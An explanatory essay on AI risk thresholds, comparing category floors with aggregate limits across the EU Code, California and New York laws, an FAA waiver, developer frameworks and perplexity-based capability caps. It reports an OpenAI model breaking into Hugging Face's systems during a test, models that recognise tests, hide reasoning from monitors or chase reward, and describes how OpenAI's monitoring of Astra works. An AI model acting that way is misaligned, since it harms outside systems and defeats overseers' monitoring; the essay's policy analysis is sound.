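Article 9 does not govern the release of general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. The AI Act sets separate obligations for the most capable of these models, and those obligations began to apply in August 2025. Enforcement began a year later, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Safety and Security chapter of the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how a developer can meet the obligations.

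Signing the Code is voluntary. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, says regulators will presume signatories to be complying with the Act, though the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. In July 2025 Meta said it would not sign, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic expressed support.

Signatories must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
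- loss of control
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including those to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code groups four kinds of weapon into one risk, but a developer can set separate limits for each.

For each of the four risks, the developer divides the possible levels of risk into tiers. It must define the tiers by what a model can do, and may add other measures, such as risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. The developer also describes which safeguards it would need at each tier. For a risk outside the four, it can use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

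This effectively sets a minimum standard in each category, but the developer chooses how strict it is. CSET argues that setting the criteria in advance stops developers from adjusting their risk tolerance just before a release. Developers can still change the criteria between releases, since the Code allows them to update their frameworks as long as they explain the changes and give the EU's AI Office access to the new version within five business days.

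A developer may proceed only if it judges each risk and the overall risk to be acceptable. The Code does not require separate tiers for the overall risk, but the developer has to explain how it will use its criteria to judge that risk and why they ensure that it is acceptable. A developer might declare the overall risk acceptable whenever each risk is, and the overall test would then add nothing to the floors. But that should be hard to justify, because the developer would have to explain why four risks just below their limits are acceptable together.

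Under the Code, developers generally assess the systemic risk of all versions of a model together, including widely used versions and advanced versions with few safeguards. A developer therefore cannot give each version its own risk allowance, though it can still give one to each separate model.

Developers must also apply their criteria with a safety margin that allows for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that understate its abilities, and people getting around the safeguards. For example, if a tier begins when a model solves half the problems in a laboratory test, a cautious developer might treat the tier as reached at 40%, in case better prompting would raise the score. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but does not specify its size.

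The Code doesn't require numerical estimates either. A developer has to estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but it can call the result "moderate" or describe the probability as unlikely and the impact as high. Developers that use only words like these have no numbers to add into a total.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and by what the model does. A frontier model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if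 a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

The law's two limits imply that one person killed or seriously injured is equivalent to about $20 million of damage, but the law does not add the two kinds of harm together. An incident that killed 40 people and did $900 million of damage would fall below both limits, although many people would think it worse than one that did $1.1 billion of damage and hurt nobody.

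The definition covers how severe a catastrophe is but not how likely it may be. The largest developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards they apply. The law does not set the thresholds or a minimum level of protection, so developers must set their own thresholds and decide on any category floors. All three example systems introduced at the start could lawfully be sold in California if their developers' frameworks allowed it.

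New York's RAISE Act originally went further. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a developer from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage. This was a test of outcomes, and the same definition covered both weapons and crimes committed by an AI model, so a court could have considered their combined probability. The test would have worked somewhat like an aggregate limit with no stated probability. Whether System B passed would have depended on what the court considered unreasonable.

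The final version, which takes effect in January 2027, drops that prohibition and follows the Californian law closely, including its threshold of more than 50 people. New York's law therefore also imposes a duty to set and follow thresholds, but it has no test of whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Two limits for a Starship flight

Rocket launches provide the clearest numerical example. In 2024 SpaceX tested its Starship rocket on flights that almost reached orbit and came down in the Indian Ocean. The FAA classed these flights as suborbital, so a limit of 1 expected casualty per 10,000 flights applied to the launch and reentry combined. If a flight had reached orbit, the same limit would have applied to the launch and the reentry separately.

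SpaceX asked for the same treatment. The FAA's *Waiver of Launch Collective Risk Limit for a Near-Orbital Trajectory* (2024) raised the limit on total risk to 2 in 10,000, provided that neither phase exceeded 1 in 10,000. Three hypothetical flights illustrate the effect, with risks in expected casualties per 10,000 flights.

| Launch | Reentry | Total | Old rule: total at most 1 | Waiver: total at most 2, each phase at most 1 |
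|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | Pass | Pass |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 | Fail | Pass |
| 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.4 | Fail | Fail |

The waiver has the form of a combined rule, but its limit on the total does almost no work, because two phases at their maximum add up to exactly 2. The limit would matter if it were lower. At 1.5, the second flight would fail even though each of its phases passes. (Rounding could also give it a small effect. If the FAA rounds to one significant figure, as it did under its 2016 rule, two phases at 1.4 would each pass, but their total of 2.8 would round to 3 and fail.)

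The FAA argued mainly that the trajectory exposed the public to less risk than an orbital flight followed by a separate reentry. If Starship failed in orbit, it might come down almost anywhere, and the agency calculated that the risk from a random reentry would be 40 to 50 times the limit of 1 in 10,000. On the near-orbital path, any debris would almost certainly fall in the Indian Ocean. The chosen path was therefore safer than the alternative, but a risk of 2 in 10,000 could still be unacceptable.

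The separate limits also protect different groups of people, an advantage the waiver does not rely on. A failed launch endangers people around the Gulf of Mexico, while a failed reentry endangers those on the other side of the world. Without them, SpaceX could have used a safe reentry to justify a launch risk of almost 2 in 10,000 near Texas.

An AI developer could try to double its allowance in the same way, by asking for separate limits for using a model inside the company and for releasing it to the public.

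### A combined rule applied to three systems

The same procedure works for the three example systems if their risks can be estimated. Suppose the limit is 1.5 expected severe events per 10,000 years for each category and 3 for the total. The assessor checks the categories first, because this needs no addition, and then the total. The assessor can then apply a safety margin like the one in the Code, in this case by raising every estimate by half and repeating both checks.

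| Check | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest category, at most 1.5 | 0.9, pass | 2.5, fail | 1.4, pass |
| Total, at most 3 | 2.7, pass | 2.7, pass | 4.2, fail |
| Highest category with the margin | 1.35, pass | 3.75, fail | 2.1, fail |
| Total with the margin | 4.05, fail | 4.05, fail | 6.3, fail |

Only System A passes without the margin, and it fails once the margin is added. Adding the margin has the same effect as lowering the category maximum to 1 and the total limit to 2.

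System A's developer then has to reduce its total risk from 2.7 to 2, in whichever categories are cheapest to reduce. System C's developer has to do the same and also reduce every category to 1 or less. System B's developer only has to reduce its biological risk from 2.5 to 1. That would bring the total to 1.2 and allow the other two risks to rise from 0.1 to 0.5 each.

The assessor has to repeat all the checks after any change. The Code likewise requires identifying, analysing and judging the risks again. Suppose better biological safeguards lead some of System B's attackers to target computer networks instead, and the cyber risk rises from 0.1 to 0.6. The total becomes 1.7, or 2.55 with the margin, and the system still passes. If the cyber risk had risen to 1.1, System B would have failed in a category where it was previously very safe.

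Adding up the margins may be too cautious, because if the errors in the three estimates are independent, the estimates are unlikely all to be too low at once. Suppose each of System A's estimates has a 95% chance of being within a factor of 1.5 of the true value, with lognormal errors as before. With independent errors, the upper end of the range for its total is about 3.5 instead of 4.05. If the errors have a common cause, such as a hidden capability that raises all three risks, 4.05 is the right figure.

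The size of the margin can matter more than the limits. If a category's maximum is 1.5, a margin of 1.5 permits an estimate of up to 1, while a margin of 10 permits only 0.15. An assessor could reasonably choose the larger margin for loss of control, where evidence is scarce. Two developers with identical tiers and test results could both follow the Code but reach opposite decisions because they chose different margins.

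### Judging the total when the parts cannot be added

According to the consultancy Maven Profserv's *Overall residual risk*, guidance on ISO 14971 rejects adding up individual risks numerically. A wrong insulin dose and a skin infection differ in severity, and the manufacturer may know one probability much better than the other. The guidance also covers risks whose probability cannot be estimated, according to iTeh Standards' *Medical devices*.

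A manufacturer can instead compare its device with similar ones or ask experts to judge the total risk. This works fairly well for an insulin pump, because doctors have used earlier pumps for decades and know how often they injure patients. Experts can then judge whether the new pump seems better or worse. AI experts have no such record of harms to compare a new frontier model against.

Rating AI risks in words can hide differences that a limit on the total should detect. Suppose an assessor calls a risk low if it is below 0.5, moderate from 0.5 to 1.5, and high above that. Systems A and C would both be moderate in all three categories, although one has a total of 2.7 and the other 4.2. An expert who saw only the ratings would have to give both systems the same overall verdict.

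Assessors can sometimes compare two models' total risk without adding up the categories. If a new model is no riskier than an accepted one in any category, and the categories do not interact in new ways, its total risk cannot be higher, whatever units are used for each category. The Code uses a related comparison to reduce some duties for a "similarly safe or safer model". Such a model must score no higher than a reference model on relevant tests and have no other known feature that makes it materially riskier. But the Code applies this comparison to one risk at a time. Such comparisons are also least useful for the newest models, because developers build them to be more capable. And if one risk rises while the others fall, the comparison cannot show which total is higher.

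A regulator could also limit how many risks may be close to their maximum. With three categories and a maximum of 1.5 each, it might allow only one category to exceed 0.75, half its maximum. The highest possible total is then 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 3. Nobody has to add up estimates for a particular system; they only have to decide whether each risk is above or below a fixed level.

This rule is cruder than a limit on the total. System A would fail because all three of its risks are 0.9, even though they add up to only 2.7. A system with risks of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75 would pass with a total of 3. The regulator also needs a common scale when it sets the maxima, or it cannot know what total the rule permits. But it can choose the scale once, in public, instead of leaving every developer to choose one privately for each model.

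Adding up or counting risks works poorly when one risk can cause another. Under the Code, one feature that can make a risk systemic is its ability to trigger other systemic risks. For example, a model that escaped its operators' control might launch cyberattacks, and those attacks might disable the systems people needed to stop it. The Code's four risks form only six pairs, so experts could check directly whether the two risks in each pair share a cause, depend on the same safeguard, or would overwhelm the same emergency services. The overall judgement would then cover links that the separate assessments had not.

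Under the Code, developers are the first to decide how much risk is too much, and they profit from judging it acceptable. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023) argues that these judgements need civic legitimacy, with guidance or involvement from regulators and a real say for the people affected. This matters most for the judgement of overall risk, because there is no calculated total for outsiders to check.

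The Code gives outsiders a partial substitute. Developers must report to the AI Office why they consider the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions those reasons would no longer hold. A developer might write that its overall judgement assumes that at most one risk is near its limit and that outsiders cannot copy the model. The AI Office could not easily disprove the judgement on the day of release, but it could find out later whether those assumptions still held.

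## How AI developers set thresholds by category

AI developers mostly set their safety rules one category of harm at a time. A developer chooses a few categories, tests what its model can do in each, and applies the safeguards attached to any capability threshold the model has reached. Someone then decides whether those safeguards are good enough for release. Ziosi and colleagues found that this decision seldom considers the total risk across categories.

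At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. They could base the thresholds on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or how people would use a model. Koessler and colleagues observed that companies were increasingly using capabilities, and that it was unclear whether these thresholds kept risk at an acceptable level.

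### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI does not release a model that has reached High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

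An online analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, lists what High triggers in the three main categories.

| Category | Safeguards that High triggers |
|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release |
| Cybersecurity | The same, and probably safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
| AI self-improvement | Security controls |

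Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A model just short of High in all three categories would trigger nothing in the table, however large its total risk. "Sufficiently minimize" also has no numerical threshold, so two members of the advisory group could agree on every test result but disagree about whether the remaining risk is small enough.

The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy matched specific capabilities to specific safety measures, according to Koessler and colleagues. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, sets "critical capability levels" in separate domains.

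Developers also add and drop categories. OpenAI included persuasion in its 2023 framework but dropped it in the April 2025 version. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a similar category, harmful manipulation, to its own framework. Manipulation is one of four risks that developers following the EU Code of Practice must assess, even if their own frameworks leave it out.

OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for complying with California's law and the EU Code. It notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal thresholds for computing power. For example, an attack that killed 500 people would be far above California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, but below OpenAI's own standard of thousands.

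### What the same label means in different categories

Koessler and colleagues criticize capability thresholds because they may represent unequal risks. This criticism applies even if every category uses the same rule. Suppose a developer requires safeguards once a model doubles an attacker's chance of success. The figures below are hypothetical, and each success causes one severe event.

| | Biological misuse | Cyberattack |
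|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per 10,000 years | 500 | 20,000 |
| Chance of success without the model | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Extra severe events if the model doubles that chance | 0.5 | 4 |
| Chance of success at which the extra risk reaches 1 | 0.3% | 0.025% |

The rule lets the cyber risk grow eight times as much as the biological risk before any safeguard applies, even though it looks even-handed. To hold the extra risk to 1 in each category, the developer would have to apply biological safeguards when the model tripled the chance of a successful biological attack, and cyber safeguards when it raised the chance of a successful cyberattack by a quarter.

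The last row shows how a developer could use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues advise. The developer maps the steps from a model's capabilities to the harm and finds the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. US nuclear regulators similarly use risk thresholds to decide which safety measures are adequate.

The result depends on the number of attempts, which nobody knows well. If there were ten times as many biological attempts, the chance of success could be allowed to rise only from 0.1% to 0.12%. Koessler and colleagues therefore do not want to set thresholds by this calculation alone. Setting thresholds is also difficult because general-purpose AI has harmful and beneficial uses, so a company has to weigh the benefits and the cost of safeguards when it decides how much risk to accept.

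They still see advantages in writing down a risk threshold. A written threshold can make spending on safety more consistent across categories, and makes it harder for a company to decide what is acceptable after seeing its own results. It also avoids fixing particular safeguards too early, since a developer can adopt better ones and keep the same limit.

It makes sense for capability thresholds to trigger safeguards, because capabilities are easier to measure than risk. But these thresholds support setting a minimum for each category more than they support letting stronger protection in one category offset weaker protection in another. If a model is rated High in biology and below High in cybersecurity, a regulator can tell which safeguards to demand, but not which risk is larger or how much protection to give up in one category for more in the other.

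The UK nuclear industry also uses two thresholds, but defines both as levels of risk, so they mean the same thing at every plant. The risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Google's 2018 AI principles came closer to judging harm in total. The company promised not to build applications likely to cause overall harm, and said it would accept a material risk only if the benefits substantially outweighed it. Koessler and colleagues call this a very vague risk threshold.

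### Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI applied the procedure to an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, in August 2026. Internal tests showed significant advances in programming and cybersecurity, and the company also consulted experts. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that the model had reached Critical.

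The "cannot rule out" standard works like a safety margin, because OpenAI acted on the highest level of ability the evidence allowed rather than on its best guess. The standard also gives developers a reason to improve their tests, since a developer with poor tests can rule out very little and has to apply expensive safeguards to models that may not need them.

The 2025 framework had not specified which safeguards the Critical threshold would trigger, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, so the company had to work them out when the model already existed. It described them on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI now required the strictest security for any task involving Astra or a specialised cyber model, and stronger isolation for model-written code. It designed its networks so that one breach would not give access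 to the internet or other internal systems. Many Astra tasks stayed paused until staff could move them to the new environments, starting with safety research.

The company also required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, such as running code. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

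Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored work needs, so the company can do about a sixth less of that work with the same computing power.

In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model was the company's first at the Critical level, and a limited release began two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Reaching the highest capability threshold therefore changed the conditions of the release but did not prevent it. A regulator who wanted to limit residual risk would still have to determine how much risk remained after the refusals, monitoring and restricted access.

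### A low misalignment score and a more capable model

Anthropic reports results for its own models in system cards, which include an automated score for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, the scores were 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The scores fell as the underlying models grew larger.

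Such a score is useful for comparing behaviour, but it does not estimate residual risk. If the score were proportional to how often a model misbehaves, Opus 5.5 would misbehave about an eighth less often than Haiku 5.5. But if Opus 5.5's greater abilities let it do 20% more damage each time, its expected damage would still be about 5% higher.

Larger models are better at recognising when someone is testing them. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, warns that this complicates the downward trend, according to IT之家. A model that behaves well only during tests would get a good score in the category where a wrong score may matter most. Adding this score to results for weapons or AI research would also mix a measure of how a model tends to behave with measures of what it can do.

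### Harms that belong to more than one category

During a test in July 2026, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident was both a cyberattack and a failure of control. Nobody had misused the model to attack Hugging Face, and safeguards against misuse by customers could not have helped because the model had not been released.

The danger came from cyber ability and loss of control together, since a model that exceeds its instructions can do much more damage if it can break into other computers. Separate teams could miss this if one considers only how much the model helps criminals and the other considers only whether it might act against its operators. Suppose new tests reveal greater cyber ability in System A, whose three risks were 0.9 each. If only the cyber team raises its estimate, to 1.1, the total is 2.9 and the system stays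 within a limit of 3. But if the same ability also raises the risk from loss of control to 1.1, the true total is 3.1 and the system should fail.

OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI had monitored only the work it considered most dangerous, mainly the internal use of its best models and their main runs of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Because OpenAI chose what to monitor based on its estimates of risk, its low estimate for this model left it without this safeguard.

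OpenAI responded by extending monitoring, alignment work and security to every stage of training. It required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. This requirement depends on a model's general capability rather than on a harm category, so it would apply even if the cyber team judged the model to be below High. Astra, however, was isolated more strictly because of its result in one category. By August 2026, OpenAI was using both general capability and category results to trigger safeguards.

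A safeguard that protects against several harms can look too expensive when the managers of each category judge it separately. Suppose monitoring reduces risk by 0.3 in each of three categories and adds 20% to computing costs. If each category's managers would pay at most 8% for that reduction, all three would reject it. Together they would pay up to 24%, so they should accept it. To avoid this mistake, someone has to compare the cost with the total benefit across all categories, even if no aggregate limit applies.

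OpenAI concluded that it needed to go beyond its existing framework, and said it would revise the document to bring together the safeguards for training and release. According to Constantin, most of the framework dated from December 2023, before the company had models that could do this much during their own training. The changes OpenAI described in August add safeguards that apply across categories but do not set a limit on total risk.

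AI self-improvement also crosses categories, because a model that speeds up AI research can make every other risk grow faster even if it doesn't hurt anyone directly. Suppose a developer sets a maximum risk of 1 for each category and reviews its models every six months, and each category's risk doubles every year as the models improve. A category at 0.7 would reach 0.99 by the next review. If AI doubled the pace of research, it would reach 1.4 and exceed the maximum. The developer would need a wider margin or more frequent reviews in every category, and adding a separate figure for self-improvement to the total would not provide either.

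### A limit on general capability

A developer could instead limit how capable a model becomes overall. Pachocki proposed this in November 2026 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Before reinforcement learning, a language model goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from a very large collection. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text that it has not seen. If *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next at position *i*, then over *N* tokens

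log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*, with *n* = *N*.

A lower figure means better predictions. This quantity is also the pretraining loss, the error that developers try to reduce during pretraining. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test data and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4.

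Pachocki links small improvements in this figure to large changes in what models can do. Below 0.8, OpenAI's models gained what he calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and a model at about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems. He expects further surprises between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what. He also expects methods for checking a model's alignment to become less reliable.

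He therefore wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none of them will cross until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. He did not propose a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

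OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, adopted the idea at the end of the month. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. It proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and these limits could change as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first test would be whether people can monitor the model.

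### How it differs from an aggregate limit

Unlike an aggregate limit, a perplexity limit doesn't include an estimate of harm. If the developer improves System A's filters, the system's total risk may fall from 2.7 to 2 while its perplexity stays the same. Systems A and C could have the same perplexity even though C's total risk is 4.2, because the difference in risk might come entirely from their safeguards and who can use them.

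The proposal has the same structure as the High and Critical thresholds, but it covers one general ability instead of several specific ones. When a model reaches the threshold, its developer must improve monitoring. The developer cannot make up for weak monitoring with very strong biological safeguards.

A perplexity limit also needs no list of harms, which is its main advantage over both category floors and an aggregate limit. Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI may not be testing for the next abilities to emerge. A limit set just above 0.70 would stop a developer before it reached the range where he expects them, even if nobody could describe the harm. Developers can measure perplexity, whereas the catch-all categories discussed earlier rely on an estimate that nobody can make.

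But a measurable quantity must also be related to danger. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, who says that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity. Pachocki agrees that this was not clear in advance. A limit at 0.70 might therefore stop a harmless model, or come too late to stop a dangerous one. Developers would choose it partly by extrapolating from a few models made by one company.

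### What perplexity leaves out

Pachocki lists four weaknesses of the measure. Two are that it does not correspond to any task people care about and that it misses progress outside pretraining, such as chain-of-thought reasoning, which makes models much more capable without reducing perplexity.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's own pretraining figures. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but does not think it is enough to base a limit on. IT之家 reports that he compared OpenAI's models using Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score for its abilities once all its training is complete.

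| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed both o1 and o3, which were more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. OpenAI's pretraining figures also changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as thezvi points out. A perplexity limit would have missed nearly all of the progress in that period.

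Perplexity may have become a more informative measure since then. Pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3, and Pachocki links OpenAI's recent advances in cybersecurity and mathematics to that improvement. How useful a perplexity limit is therefore depends on whether the next dangerous abilities come mainly from pretraining or from later training. The evidence from 2023 to 2025 favours Kaplan's view. Pachocki's has more support from 2026, though reinforcement learning may also have contributed to the recent advances.

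Pachocki's third difficulty is comparing companies, because they use different training and test data. They also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the log-perplexity even when two models predict the text equally well. For example, a passage with a total loss of 200 has a log-perplexity of 0.80 when divided into 250 tokens, but 0.91 when divided into 220 longer tokens. That gap is as large as the one between GPT-4 and the models that Pachocki calls transformative. Developers could remove this distortion by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead, but differences in the data would remain.

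OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them, according to the Greek outlet Infocom. Some critics suspect that the curve's shape partly reflects how OpenAI measured it. A shared limit would need a common test set that independent evaluators kept secret, because a model trained on the text would predict it unusually well.

Under a limit, a developer would also benefit if its model predicted the test text badly. For example, it could leave most computer code out of pretraining and teach the model to program later. The model would then score poorly on a test made of code but might end up almost as good at programming as it would have been otherwise. Kaplan warns about this kind of manipulation, citing Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it.

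The fourth weakness is that nobody knows the lowest possible loss, which is above zero because some text is unpredictable even to a perfect model. If this floor is 0.5, going from 0.8 to 0.7 removes a third of the remaining avoidable error. If it is 0.6, the same step removes half. Pachocki expects smaller gains in perplexity to bring larger leaps in ability as models approach the floor, so equally spaced limits could permit ever larger increases in capability.

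A limit on pretraining alone might increase the risk of misalignment, one of the risks it is meant to control, because developers could respond by using more reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that poorly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue a high score or other unintended aims, and Anthropic's misalignment scores were better for models with more pretraining. The evidence is weak, since the scores cover few models and larger models are better at recognizing tests, but it gives developers a reason to check alignment separately, whatever general limit they adopt.

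Kaplan would combine several measures:

- a capability index that scores models after all their training
- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- records of how much AI is speeding up AI research
- outside auditors working inside each company
- a delay before a developer uses a new model internally to build its successor

OpenAI also wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, so the two companies disagree mainly about how much weight to give it. A rule could require extra safeguards when a model crosses a threshold on either perplexity or the capability index. Given the figures in the table, o3 would trigger this rule because of its index score of 149, and GPT-4.5 because of its loss.

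They also differ about monitoring. Kaplan accepts that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. But he thinks monitors that improve along with the models can still catch specific misbehaviour, such as escaping a test environment or tampering with an evaluation. If he is right, developers may need to keep improving monitoring, more than they need a single breakthrough, before they can pass the first limit.

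Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is an even simpler general measure. Koessler and colleagues recommend it only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, because it is a poor proxy for risk. The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, many of them far fewer. A filter at 10²⁶ would therefore miss most of a leading developer's models in a year when AI abilities were advancing quickly.

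### Amodei's legislative principles

Hours before Altman and Brockman's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published five principles for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of AI's risks depends on choices such as which safeguards developers use and how they test them. His proposed mandatory tests would focus on biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other risks to national security, according to a hostile but detailed summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would run the tests.

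The government could block a model's release, training or use inside the company if the risk was unacceptable. This would close a gap in rules that apply only at release, which don't cover models still in testing, like the one in the Hugging Face incident. The tests would follow risk categories, but a power to block "unacceptable risk" could in principle cover a model whose risks were each tolerable but too high in total. Legislators would have to state whether it did.

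Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that the proposals include safety thresholds that a company must meet before advancing its models further, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build a more advanced one. The wait has the unusual advantage of slowing development most when development is fastest. A 90-day wait would halve the pace if each model would otherwise help produce its successor in 90 days, but would reduce it by only a fifth if each generation took a year. Regulators could apply the wait without measuring capability or estimating risk, although they would still have to define which models it covered.

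Amodei considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable. US Representative Greg Casar disagrees and, with Senator Bernie Sanders, has proposed a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Such a ban sets a capability threshold that no safeguards would allow a developer to cross. It rules out offsetting because it would apply regardless of the benefits or the protection in other categories. Someone would still have to decide in advance which models people could not control.
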